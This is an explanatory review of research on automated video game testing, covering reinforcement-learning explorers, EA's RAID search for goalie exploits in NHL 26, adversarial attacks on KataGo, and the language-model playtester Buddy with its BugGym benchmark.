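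Random inputs also lead to new situations, but mostly near the start of a game. In a combat game, a character that moves at random will usually lose the first fight, so an agent has to play fairly well to explore later fights and find bugs there.

### Wuji: winning and exploring at the same time

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, tried to develop both abilities together. Zheng and colleagues included three researchers from the Fuxi AI Lab of NetEase, a Chinese game company. They first analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four test oracles:

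- The crash oracle detects that the game has stopped running.
- The stuck oracle detects that play can't continue, for example because an action fails to finish within a time limit.
- The logic oracle tests rules that developers have written down, such as a rule that dead opponents cannot attack.
- The balance oracle tests limits on difficulty, such as the shortest time in which anyone should be able to win a fight.

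The first two oracles, which detect crashes and stuck games, require little knowledge of the particular game because these failures look much the same across games. The other two work only if someone has decided beforehand what the game should allow.

Each agent in Wuji is a neural network that chooses actions according to the state of the game. The program keeps a whole population of them and improves it in a cycle:

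1. Every agent plays, and the program records how well it did and how much of the game it explored.
2. The program selects agents by both results.
3. Crossover and mutation of the networks' weights produce new agents.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agents further, and the cycle starts again.

Selecting by two results is called multi-objective optimisation. Here is an invented population of four agents:

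| Agent | Fights won | Different states reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2,000 |
| B | 50% | 6,000 |
| C | 40% | 3,000 |
| D | 5% | 7,000 |

Agent C is worse than B in both columns, so the program can discard it. None of the other three is worse than another in both, so all are worth keeping. If the program added the columns into a single score, someone would have to decide how many new states equal one win, and a poor choice could fill the population with strong fighters that always take the same route. If the program keeps A and D, they might produce a descendant that survives the early fights and then explores the later parts of the game.

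Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on one simple game and two popular commercial ones. It found three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, and the developers confirmed all three. Three bugs is a small number, but the evidence is firmer than it was for the goals in FIFA 99.

### Walking through walls at EA

EA's research group, SEED, began with small levels built for testing. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2020) used four of them. The agents earned a reward for getting closer to a goal, not yet for reaching new situations. In one level, the researchers had left a wall without its collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through an object, and the agents learned to walk through it. Another level contained five places where a character could get stuck, and the agents found all five.

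Heat maps showed where the agents had been, but the researchers gave no coverage percentages. This reward did not encourage high coverage, because an agent that has found a shortcut to the goal gains nothing by exploring the rest of the level.

A year later, in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) removed the goal and rewarded the agents only for novelty. They built a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with lifts, climbable walls and rocks that a character could cross only by a series of jumps.

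The program stores a list of points that the agents have visited. An agent more than five metres from every stored point has found a new one, which the program adds to the list. Otherwise, the program adds a visit to the nearest point. The reward is

reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N* ÷ 500)

where *N* is the number of visits to that point so far, counting all the agents together. The first visit earns 0.499, the hundredth 0.4, the four hundredth 0.1 and the five hundredth nothing. Standing still adds visits to the same point, so waiting there soon stops paying as well.

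Gordillo and colleagues chose the five-metre distance by experiment, as a compromise. A much shorter distance gives the program too many points to store and compare, while with a longer one the agents may walk for a long time without earning a new reward, which makes learning harder.

Each attempt lasted one minute of game time. The agent then started again from a point that some agent had already reached, and the program chose points with few visits more often. An agent could therefore continue from the top of a cliff without climbing it first. Because agents only started from places already reached, a chain of these short attempts linked every recorded point to the original starting position.

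Gordillo and colleagues also let the agents ignore the navigation mesh, which many games use to map where computer-controlled characters can walk. A tester confined to the mesh would miss many of the places where players get through by accident.

With 320 agents running at once, the program covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours. Random agents, which also restarted from visited points, reached only the easily accessible areas because they never managed the jumps and climbs that led to the rest. The trained agents did better when they received a picture of the scene as well as measurements of their position, speed and distance from nearby objects.

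The 90 percent figure is based on an estimate that the agents could reach at most 25,000 points. After a day, the agents had not visited about 2,500 of these, which were probably among the hardest to reach. In a real game, an unknown route through a wall could lead to an area that nobody had included in the total.

### Routes that the designers had not planned

Coverage alone doesn't identify a fault, so Gordillo and colleagues added ways to sort the records. A designer could create a simple test oracle by drawing a boundary around the map or an area that players should not enter, and the program would save the route of any agent that crossed it. This caught agents leaving through a section of wall whose collision box the researchers had deliberately removed.

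It also found faults that nobody had planted. Some agents got stuck in a gap between two objects, and the game's physics eventually threw them into the sky and off the map. The researchers fixed this by closing the gap. The agents also found a way into one of two other areas that the researchers had meant to be inaccessible.

The program looked for places where players might get stuck by counting how many attempts ended at each point. A count far higher than the rest suggested a trap. This revealed all the traps the researchers had planted and an unplanned one in a gap between two platforms.

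The discovery closest to an exploit was a corner where agents could climb to a high platform without taking the lift, because the slope of the walls was slightly wrong. No boundary would have caught this, because players were supposed to reach the platform. The program had joined the visited points into a network, which the researchers could search for a path between any two points. One path went up the wall. After they adjusted the slope, the new path used the lift.

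A person still had to recognise that the first path was a mistake. In a game with hidden shortcuts, a designer might have left the same climb in to reward skilful players.

Gordillo and colleagues made the map for their experiment and found some of its faults during early design, so the results are weak evidence of how many faults would remain in a game close to release. However, they describe a simpler program, Walk Monster, that had already helped with a commercial puzzle game, The Witness. It tested whether players could get stranded or walk to places they should not reach. It succeeded with fairly simple rules, partly because movement in that game is effectively two-dimensional.

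### What counts as new

EA's reward depends only on position. An agent that returns to the same spot with another weapon, or with one health point left, earns no extra reward. The search might therefore miss a bug that appears only when a player carries a certain item through a certain door. Counting such details as part of the state could address this, but it would multiply the number of states. With ten weapons and five levels of health, 25,000 positions would become 1.25 million states.

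Reading positions from a game also requires access to its internal data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Inspector*, avoided this by using only the picture on the screen. Exact pictures almost never repeat, so counting visits would not work. Their program instead contains two neural networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to predict the first one's output for the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the prediction error:

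reward = ‖*f*(picture) − *g*(picture)‖²

Here *f* is the fixed network and *g* is the one that learns. After *g* has trained on many similar pictures, it predicts *f*'s output well and the reward is small. An unfamiliar view usually produces a larger error and therefore a larger reward.

In two sample games for the Unreal Engine, a shooter and an action game, these agents covered more of the map than a human tester did. Liu and colleagues report two probable bugs. In a corner of the shooter, the character could stand in the air after a jump, and in the action game it could step into a rock. The first might matter in a match if the spot gave a clear view of opponents. Inspector does not detect bugs itself, so a developer would need to add a detector or have people look through the pictures.

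The agents could also examine objects. After learning from 25 recordings of human testers, an agent that detected a health pack walked all the way around it. The testers had done the same to check that it looked right from every side.

Other groups count what an agent has done to the objects in a game. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, used a maze game in which buttons open and close doors, sometimes in distant rooms. Because an agent that presses a button may not see which door moves, they added a second agent that only observes and passes on what it sees. The pair usually achieved higher coverage than one agent and often took less time, because the active agent got stuck less often. On the largest levels, however, coverage reached only about 55 percent. The researchers left detecting faulty behaviour to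 future work.

The main coverage measure treats each button being pressed or not pressed, and each door being open or closed, as a separate condition. A level with four buttons and three doors has 14 conditions, and an agent can meet all of them in a short session. If every button and door could change independently, there would be 128 combinations. A test could therefore reach full coverage and still miss an exploit that needs two doors open and a third closed.

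### Looking inside the code

Coverage can also refer to the program itself. Code splits into branches wherever different conditions lead to different outcomes, such as a bullet hitting or missing. *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games* (2025) describes a search that evolves neural networks to reach these branches in small games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. An earlier version targeted one branch at a time and could waste effort on an unreachable branch. Targeting many at once raised average coverage on 20 games from 75.9 to 81.3 percent and cut search time by 93 percent.

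In *CA2*, Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can visit a state without running all the code connected with it. For example, a character beside a tree can chop it down or walk away, and each choice runs different functions, which are named pieces of code. The team, from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, trained an agent to reach a particular function on request.

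At each step, the agent receives the name of the target function, the usual information about the scene, and the call stack, which here means an ordered list of the functions its last action triggered. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, chooses the next action based on the last several steps.

CA2 has no reward for novelty. It learned from recordings of people testing the games, 300 for the survival game Crafter and 200 for a simpler robot game made with the Godot engine. The researchers left out functions that run at every step whatever the player does, which reduced the possible targets from 293 to 94 in Crafter and from 34 to 24 in the robot game. They then compared their best agent with the same kind of agent without the call stack:

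| Measure | Without call stack | With call stack |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter: attempts that reached the target | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| Robot game: attempts that reached the target | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Crafter: functions covered | 93.0% | 96.9% |
| Robot game: functions covered | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Directing the agent to a specific function would be most useful after an update, when a developer could send it to the changed function repeatedly, under different conditions, without waiting for general exploration to reach it. However, the agent missed its target in about half its attempts. It also learns from recordings of human testers, so it has no example to follow for a function that doesn't appear in them.

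The gain depended on an extra network layer that related the functions in the list to one another. When Adaikkappan and colleagues instead added together numerical codes for the functions, the agent reached its target in 47.6 percent of attempts in Crafter, no better than without the call stack. Recording the functions slowed the two games by at most 5 to 8 percent, but the researchers expect the slowdown to become a problem in larger games. They report no bugs found by the agent.

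SAGE (Zhang, 2025) is also designed to choose tests after an update. A language model guides agents as they explore the game, and SAGE then reduces their recorded play to a small set of tests that have good coverage, need few resources to run and include some rare situations. It uses each update's notes to decide which tests to run first.

### When a winning trick looks like ordinary play

The kick-off goal in FIFA 18 would pass nearly every test described here. The ball stays on the pitch, and the game neither crashes nor gets stuck. A coverage program would probably record the same positions and run the same code for passes, crosses and headers during any ordinary match, so the kick-off goal would then add almost nothing to its coverage.

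Some earlier exploits would be easier to catch. In Rise of Atlantis, a crash oracle would have reported the troop of minus one person as soon as it fought, but would have missed the endless grain farming, which followed the rules exactly. In Q*bert, a time limit on each round would have exposed the blinking pyramid, but a test for a frozen game would not, because the character kept hopping and the score kept rising.

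Rewards for novelty can also lead an agent away from a sweet spot, because the reward falls each time the agent returns to it. Suppose a shooting game has a ledge from which a player can hit everyone else and nobody can hit back. EA's formula would reward the first agents to climb onto it, but after 500 visits it would give no more reward for staying there. The map would show only that agents had reached the ledge. To discover that the ledge was unfair, someone would have to count how many fights a player wins from there.

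Wuji has a better chance of finding the ledge because it also rewards winning. Its agents could learn to stay there, but might look like good players. The balance oracle would help only if the developers had set a suitable limit, such as 20 wins in a row. A very skilful player might pass that limit without an exploit, and a higher limit could miss a slightly weaker exploit.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), lists state coverage and the accuracy of a tester's verdicts as separate measures. Better exploration gives the tester more play to examine, but the tester still needs a written rule for judging it. Rules for detecting a missing wall or a fall through the floor are easy to write and apply to the whole map. A search for winning tricks has to account for how often a trick succeeds, which is why Fuchs and colleagues kept scoring as the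 main aim when they looked for exploits in NHL 26.

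## NHL 26: finding many different ways to beat the goalie

Fuchs and colleagues, a team at EA, wanted a search that would find many winning tricks without waiting for developers to fix each one. They tested it on the goalie in a pre-release version of NHL 26, EA's ice hockey game released in September 2025. Playtesters had been looking for weaknesses in this goalie by hand, and had to start again whenever a developer changed its behaviour.

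EA changed the goalie a great deal for this edition, and its *NHL 26 Gameplay Deep Dive* lists more than 80 new save animations. EA also concedes there that in earlier games, quickly moving the puck from forehand to backhand or passing it across the front of the goal beat the goalie too easily.

The team's method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains one agent after another to score. An agent gets no reward for a goal that closely resembles those of an earlier agent. Coverage-seeking agents also look for variety, but RAID rewards only different ways of scoring.

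### Twenty runs and two shots

Fuchs and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent controls one skater, who starts near the centre line and faces only the goalie. It earns a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's formula rates as likely to score.

Twenty agents trained separately, each with a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the chance events in the game. Training took between 16 and 152 minutes per agent. Nine agents learned to take a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned to take a backhand shot from the right. The positions within each group were much the same.

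Reinforcement learning should settle on these two shots if they are better than the rest. It may still occasionally settle on a third. If one run in 20 ended that way, 20 runs would have a 36 percent chance of missing it. But a developer who kept repeating the training to find it would mostly get the same two shots again.

If both shots are exploits, the search is largely stuck, like the one in StarCraft, until someone fixes the goalie. If they are good hockey, the goalie doesn't need fixing, but someone has to change the reward so that later agents ignore those shots.

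### Withholding the reward

RAID makes that change automatically:

1. The program starts with a list of known strategies, which can be empty.
2. It trains a new agent until the agent scores in 90 percent of its attempts or has gone 50,000 training steps without improving.
3. It takes the best version of the agent and lets it play until it has scored 100 goals. It records the most common shot type and the average position of the puck just before the shot.
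4. It adds this strategy to the list, unless the agent scores in less than 10 percent of its attempts.
5. It starts training another agent from scratch. A goal now earns no reward if it has the same shot type as a listed strategy and comes from within 2 metres of that strategy's position. The program then returns to step 3.

As a formula, the reward for a goal with shot type *t* from position *p* is

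reward = 0, if the list contains a strategy with type *t* and a position at most 2 m from *p*

reward = the normal reward, otherwise

Suppose the list contains a snapshot from (−3.0, 4.0) and a backhand from (2.5, 3.0). The first number is metres to the right of the goal's centre, and the second is metres out from the goal line. These positions and the new goals in the table are invented.

| New goal | Distance from the listed strategy of the same type | Reward |
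|---|---|---|
| Backhand from (3.5, 4.5) | √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.8 m | None |
| Backhand from (4.5, 4.5) | √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m | Normal |
| Snapshot from (3.5, 4.5) | √(6.5² + 0.5²) = 6.5 m | Normal |
| Wrist shot from (2.5, 3.0) | No wrist shot listed | Normal |

The first and third goals come from the same spot, but only the backhand is too close to a known strategy.

The 2-metre limit came from feedback from the NHL development team. A playtester who finds the results too similar can raise it to 4 metres, which blocks four times the area around each strategy. Playtesters can also fill the list beforehand with scoring methods the designers like, or with known exploits the studio hasn't been able to fix.

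The 10 percent rule in step 4 keeps the results of failed training off the list. An agent might get stuck on a clumsy wrist shot that scores 5 percent of the time, although a better agent could score often from the same place. Listing that shot would stop all later agents from looking there.

### What counts as a different strategy

Other researchers have worked for years on quality diversity, a field that develops methods for finding solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) mentions the use of these methods to map the possible decks of a card game and ways of playing them.

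Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used one such method, MAP-Elites, to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play a football simulator. MAP-Elites keeps a grid in which each cell holds the best candidate of its kind. Here each candidate was a starting arrangement of the footballers and the ball, grouped by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball was in. The search repeatedly took an arrangement from the grid, shifted the positions slightly and measured how much better another program did than TiZero from there. If the gap was bigger than for the arrangement already in that cell, the new arrangement replaced it.

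Each area has its own cell, so a serious weakness near one goal cannot replace a milder one near the other. The search found arrangements in which TiZero misjudged the offside rule, and some in which it scored own goals.

Both this grid and RAID's list depend on someone's choice of what to compare. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) objects that hand-made descriptions limit a search to the kinds of variety people thought of beforehand. Its program instead derives a description from how often each policy visits different situations.

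Automatic measures can also go wrong. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a footballer standing far behind an attack. If he takes random actions, a measure that compares actions will treat the team's play as new, although the attack is the same. The paper recommends measuring how far apart the resulting game situations are. RAID does something similar with the position of the puck.

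Fuchs and colleagues chose a measure specific to hockey so that playtesters could adjust it themselves. They contrast it with *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which makes a group of policies as different as possible while requiring each to earn at least a fraction α of the best achievable reward. A playtester can picture 2 metres on the ice more easily than an α of 0.9. The α rule could also exclude exploits. If the best strategy scored 90 percent of the time and reward depended only on goals, an α of 0.9 would exclude any strategy that scored less than 81 percent of the time, including an exploit that worked half the time.

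### One agent at a time

DOMiNO trains its policies together, so each learns to differ from others that are still changing. *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (Leon, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) found that DOMiNO struggled in complex, fast-moving settings such as the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and introduced a more elaborate version that learned several competitive driving styles. Fuchs and colleagues instead simplified the method. In RAID, the list stays fixed while an agent trains, so the agent's task does not change.

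Training agents one at a time could give worse results, because an early agent might take a place that a better-planned group would have left free. Fu and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. In RAID's terms, suppose the strategies in the best possible group are all more than 4 metres apart. A search that trains agents one at a time and requires only 2 metres between them can find just as many strategies, with at least the same total reward.

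This is because each new entry on the list can block at most one member of the ideal group. If it blocked two, both would be within 2 metres of it and so at most 4 metres apart, too close for both to be in the group. Suppose the ideal group has three strategies that score 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The first agent can score at least 80 percent of the time. Its entry blocks at most one of the two best strategies, so the second agent can score at least 70 percent, and by the same argument the third can score at least 60. The proof assumes that every agent finds the best strategy still allowed, which real training can't guarantee.

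Withholding reward for familiar play is also older than RAID. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared each attempt with what earlier policies would probably have done. If the attempt was unusual enough, the new policy learned from the game's reward. Otherwise it learned only from a reward for behaving differently. On one hard map in StarCraft II, six rounds produced six visibly different ways to win. The test for unusual attempts adds up probabilities over a whole attempt, so a playtester would find it much harder to adjust than a distance on the ice.

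### Playing with a controller

Fuchs and colleagues restricted their agent during training so that people could reproduce what it learned. It uses the inputs of an ordinary controller, with one thumbstick for skating, another for moving the hockey stick, and five buttons for dekes, which are feints meant to draw the goalie out of position. It can press only one button at a time.

The agent makes a decision every five frames, which is 12 times per second if the game runs at 60 frames per second. The program then smooths the stick movements with a moving average and a factor of 0.2. In the usual form of this calculation,

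new stick position = 0.2 × position the agent chose + 0.8 × previous stick position

If the agent pushes a centred stick all the way forward, the stick has moved 20 percent of the way after one step, 36 percent after two and 67 percent after five. The agent therefore can't move the stick instantly from one side to the other.

These limits don't remove all of the agent's advantages. It receives exact positions and speeds for the puck, the net and the goalie, and can respond at its next decision, at most a twelfth of a second later. People usually need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see. The smoothing slows the controller's sticks but not its buttons, so a well-timed deke might still be easier for the agent than for a person.

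The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, rewards an agent for varying its choices as well as for scoring. RAID needs this variety because an agent has to keep trying other shots when the shot it uses most earns nothing. The algorithm also learns repeatedly from stored experience, which saves time when a game is slow to simulate.

Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues had tried the same algorithm at EA to fly helicopters in Battlefield 2042 and move through zero gravity in Dead Space (*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, 2023). It needed much less play than Proximal Policy Optimization, but its results were less stable, and they preferred Proximal Policy Optimization. Instability does less harm in RAID, because the 10 percent rule keeps most failed agents off the list and the program moves on to the next agent.

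### What the search found

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice on a single PC with a powerful graphics card. The first run trained 30 agents in 48 hours and the second trained 10 in 14 hours, so training took about an hour and a half per agent. Within their first ten agents, the runs found both shots that the 20 separate trainings had found, plus eight others.

The rule guarantees that the listed strategies differ, so the useful test is whether agents can still score once the easiest goals earn nothing. In the longer run of 30 agents, the first ten all passed the 10 percent cut-off. Later agents failed more often, and 11 of the 30 ended below it. Only three of the last 11 found a strategy good enough to list, and the researchers stopped there.

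That left 19 strategies, but 10 percent is a low threshold for an exploit. In real National Hockey League shootouts, where a skater also faces the goalie alone, roughly a third of attempts score. A strategy that barely met the threshold would be a poor choice for most players.

The agents also varied what they did before shooting, although the rule does not depend on this. Agents 12 and 13 in the longer run shot from almost the same place, but they skated in from opposite sides, and one took a backhand while the other took a snapshot.

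The best evidence that RAID finds real exploits comes from the development team. The researchers showed them the results of the first experiment, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game that still had those faults, so they had known exploits to compare with. The matches also show that people can find and use at least some of what the agents learn, which neither FIFA 99 study showed for its evolved sequences.

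Fuchs and colleagues do not report how many exploits the playtesters had found in total, so the share that RAID missed is unknown. They also do not identify any exploit that was new to the testers. Like the Calgary group, they keep details private, including which six strategies matched, to avoid helping players abuse them.

The playtesters had needed sessions lasting hours, so RAID may not have taken less time. Its advantage is that it runs unattended, so a studio can start it on Friday evening and have a list of strategies to look through by Monday.

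The search can find only exploits that work for one skater against a goalie. It could not have found the exploit in earlier NHL games that used a pass across the front of the goal, because that pass needs a teammate. A strategy that scores when only the goalie is defending may also fail when another defender is in the way.

### Goals without a shot

Some agents surprised the researchers by learning to score without shooting. They earned the goal reward however the puck crossed the line, and the extra reward for bringing the puck closer may have encouraged them to hold on to it.

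The program that recorded strategies stored a position and shot type only when an agent took a shot, so it recorded nothing for goals scored without one. Later agents could therefore keep earning full reward for the same trick. Fuchs and colleagues corrected the program to use the puck's last position before the goal in these cases, and they show these goals as a separate type.

This mistake was not possible in the 2004 search in FIFA 99, because its condition did not involve shots. RAID needs more information because it has to compare goals to determine whether they are alike, and the researchers' first description of a goal left out a kind of goal they had not imagined.

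### Agents with two habits

RAID describes each agent by one average position, which works badly for an agent that scores from two places. The eighth agent of the shorter run took wrist shots from one of two areas, depending on where it started. It scored about a third of its 100 goals more than 2 metres from its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots.

Suppose, as a more extreme case, that an agent scores 50 goals from 3 metres to the left of the goal's centre and 50 from 3 metres to the right, all at the same distance from the goal line and with the same type of shot. The average position is in the middle, 3 metres from both places. The next agent can score from both places again and get full reward, while the rule blocks shots from the middle, where nobody has scored.

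A repeated strategy wastes an hour or two of computing. Blocking the middle could be worse, because the program would miss any real exploit there and nobody would know it had stopped looking.

Fuchs and colleagues have also seen agents use different types of shot from their two positions. If 60 of an agent's goals are wrist shots and 40 are backhands, the program records only the wrist shot. The researchers suggest sorting an agent's goals into clusters before recording them. The list could then contain a separate entry for each cluster, with its own position and shot type.

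### Has the exploit gone?

Fuchs and colleagues warn that if a developer changes the goalie to stop an exploit and a second run of RAID doesn't find it, that is only weak evidence that the change worked. When they ran RAID twice against the same goalie, it found mostly similar strategies but in a different order, and the eighth strategy from each run did not appear in the other.

If a run has a 70 percent chance of finding a certain exploit, the next run will still miss it three times in ten after a repair that does nothing. A strategy can also disappear from the results because an agent found a nearby one first. For example, if two backhand strategies lie 1.5 metres apart, finding one blocks the other.

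Playing the old agent against the new goalie isn't a reliable check either. An agent learns the exact behaviour of the goalie it trained against, so it may stop scoring just because the new goalie starts moving slightly earlier. An agent or a person who adjusted to this change could still score as easily as before.

Research on the board game Go gives an example of this. In 2022, researchers found that a simple trick could beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by leading it to form a ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo's developer added positions like these to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that the retrained program never lost to the original attacking program. But when they trained the attacker further against the new version, using 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, it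 won up to 92 percent of games with a slight variation on the old trick.

They then tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning from each other. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but lost 81 percent of its games to a new attacker that again used a ring.

A hockey goalie is a much simpler opponent than KataGo and may not have the same kind of weakness. The comparison may become closer as developers use machine learning to train more goalkeepers. Frostbite, EA's game engine group, describes using deep reinforcement learning for the goalkeepers in FC 26.

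Fuchs and colleagues leave the check to playtesters, who have to imitate the old strategy against the repaired goalie. Human testers can adjust when the goalie reacts a little differently. They can also fail because their timing is poor, so they should first make sure they can score with the strategy in the old version. The Go results suggest they should then vary it, for example by starting further to one side or shooting a moment later.

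RAID could help with this if a developer reversed its rule, which Fuchs and colleagues do not describe doing. The new agents would earn a reward only for goals of the repaired type from within 2 metres of the old position, so training would not favour a better shot elsewhere. The developer could train several agents with different seeds. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of finding a surviving exploit, four agents would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. A playtester would still have to try the trick by hand, because nobody knows the true chance.

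### Telling exploits from good play

RAID produces a list of ways to score, and people have to decide which are exploits. Fuchs and colleagues do not think a better reward could easily replace this judgement, since exploits are "hard to define before first seeing them". The goals scored without a shot support this view, because the researchers had not foreseen that kind of goal at all.

The type and position of a shot are not enough to decide whether scoring with it is an exploit. Leon Draisaitl, a star forward, often shoots from sharp angles near the goal line, and EA promoted the realism of *NHL 26* (2025) by having his computer-controlled version do the same. A few months later, the game's update notes listed improved goalie reactions to shots from sharp angles. EA wanted players to see these shots, but evidently also thought the goalie was handling them badly.

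Dekes raise the same problem. They are meant to fool the goalie, but one that always worked would be an exploit. RAID can measure how often a deke leads to a goal, but a designer has to decide what rate is too high. That limit might reasonably be higher for a difficult series of feints than for a single button press, and RAID doesn't measure difficulty.

RAID's list can also hide an exploit that resembles a strategy a designer has approved. Suppose the approved strategy is a backhand that scores after a skilful deke, but the goalie also fails to react when a skater simply glides across and shoots a backhand from the same spot. The program treats the two as the same strategy, so later agents earn no reward for the simple version. A playtester could avoid this by leaving approved strategies off the list at first, or by adding the skater's route to the comparison.

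The development team at least had only 19 strategies to review from the longer run. Each had many recorded goals, and a designer could watch a few examples of every strategy in an afternoon.

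## Role-playing games: language models that play and report bugs

People have to work out what is wrong with the goals RAID finds, and RAID has to train new agents for each game. An agent built on a general language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does not need that training. It can read a quest, try to complete it and describe whatever went wrong.

Playtesting with language models used to work mainly in simple settings. In *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (2025), Zhao and Tang noted that most research dealt with text-based games or games with a robust programming interface. By November 2026, a Riot Games agent called Buddy could finish a three-dimensional role-playing game it had never seen (Maniar and Banatt, *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, 2026).

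They tested it on Dogwood, an unpublished fantasy game in which players explore, talk to characters, collect items and fight turn-based battles. A model that finishes a well-known game may be remembering the solution from online guides. Nobody has written a guide to Dogwood, and the same is true of the unreleased games that developers want to test.

### How Buddy plays

Buddy combines a commercial or open language model with a harness, the software that lets a model use tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. Both are general products that a studio can replace when better ones appear. Only the tools for seeing and acting in the game are specific to Dogwood.

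The model issues commands, such as going to a place, talking to a character or buying an item, instead of pressing buttons. The game carries out each command and returns the result in text. If a wall blocks the way, the result shows that the character did not arrive, and the model can try another route. The model can also request a list of nearby characters and objects, or a screenshot when the text does not explain why it is stuck.

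For longer tasks, the model writes short programs that combine these commands. For example, it can search for a certain enemy by listing likely places on the map and visiting each until the enemy appears. If the model stops before reaching its goal, the software prompts it to continue.

Told only to "win the game", Buddy completed all 18 milestones of the main quest and a side quest in 12 of 14 runs. The successful runs took between 22 minutes and about two and a half hours. The median cost was $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and $13.60 with the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. The character in these runs was invincible and won every fight instantly, so the runs did not test combat.

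Written instructions can also give Buddy a style of play. When Maniar and Banatt told it to win through heroic conquest, it ended the game in a confrontation with the Goblin King, and when they told it to avoid unnecessary conflict, it finished through diplomacy. A developer could tell it to attack everyone it meets, or to trade for as much gold as possible. The gold instruction might well have led an agent to the endless grain farming in Rise of Atlantis.

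Maniar and Banatt do not claim that these styles faithfully imitate people. Luo and colleagues make the same point about personality prompts in general, which can widen a search without representing any real group of players. A developer could use such prompts to look for faults, but not to estimate how many customers would encounter a given fault.

### What goes into a report

When something seems wrong, Buddy fills in a form stating what it expected, what it observed, and whether the problem blocks further play. The software adds the character's position, the state of the quest, the time and the latest screenshot. If Buddy marks the problem as blocking, the session ends.

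Many of Buddy's reports in Dogwood came from faults in the navigation mesh. In one run, the character got stuck between a cart and a large rock. The agent tried several ways out, freed itself and went on with the quest.

A trained agent such as EA's could have found the same trap, but a person would have had to notice an unusual cluster of failed attempts on a map, whereas Buddy's report explains the problem in one sentence. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) also notes that earlier trained agents could expose exploits but did not describe what was wrong.

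### The BugGym test

To measure how many faults Buddy finds, Maniar and Banatt built BugGym, a set of 48 quests in Dogwood. Each quest has a clean version and a version with a planted bug. The bugs fall into seven types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Cross-quest interference | Two quests cause problems when a player does both at once |
| Irreversible player actions | A player can destroy an item that the quest requires |
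| Entity placement | A key objective is missing or out of reach |
| Wrong directions | The instructions do not match the actual task |
| Balance concerns | A key item drops 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent |
| Visual immersion breaks | An object floats in the air |
| Too much information | The quest log gives away a twist |

Four models each played all 96 versions. The agent had information about who would give it the quest and where to start, but it had no access to the game's source code or the list of planted bugs.

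A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged the reports. This judge could read the source code, the answer key describing the planted bugs, and the full record of each session. If a report did not match a planted bug, the judge checked whether the game contained the reported fault anyway. Maniar and Banatt then calculated

recall = planted bugs found ÷ 48

precision = reports the judge confirmed ÷ all reports

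| Model | Planted bugs found | Recall | Reports | Precision | Unplanted bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 43.8% | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 54.2% | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 64.6% | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 64.6% | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |

The judge confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and found the other inconclusive, so a developer would waste little time on false reports. Many of the confirmed reports would be repeats, though. Only 31 of them can concern planted bugs, because each planted bug appeared in a single session. The other 35 must describe the same 11 unplanted bugs, some of them several times.

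The differences between models are less certain because Luna and Sol had 30 minutes per quest, while Astra and Argon had 45, and each model played each version only once.

Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, and it is unclear from the scores whether they never reached those bugs or saw them but did not recognize them as bugs. *WorldAuditBench* (2026), a test with 213 tasks in interactive 3D worlds, separates these two failures and found that agents make both. On the same tasks, Luo and colleagues report that people succeeded 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a team of small trained explorers whose records were reviewed by a large model.

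The judge's verdicts also need checking. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that language models can favour their own output and that a tester and its judge may make the same mistakes. Three of the four models in BugGym came from the same company as the judge, and Sol judged its own reports. Gemini had the lowest precision, which could mean that the judge was biased or that Gemini made more mistakes. Having people review a sample of the reports would help settle this.

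### Earlier tests: TITAN and GBQA

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a program that tested two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN used GPT-4o, a much older model than the one Buddy used, and gave it a simplified description of the game and a short list of sensible actions. After 20 actions without progress, TITAN prompted the model to reconsider its plan and decide whether it had encountered a bug.

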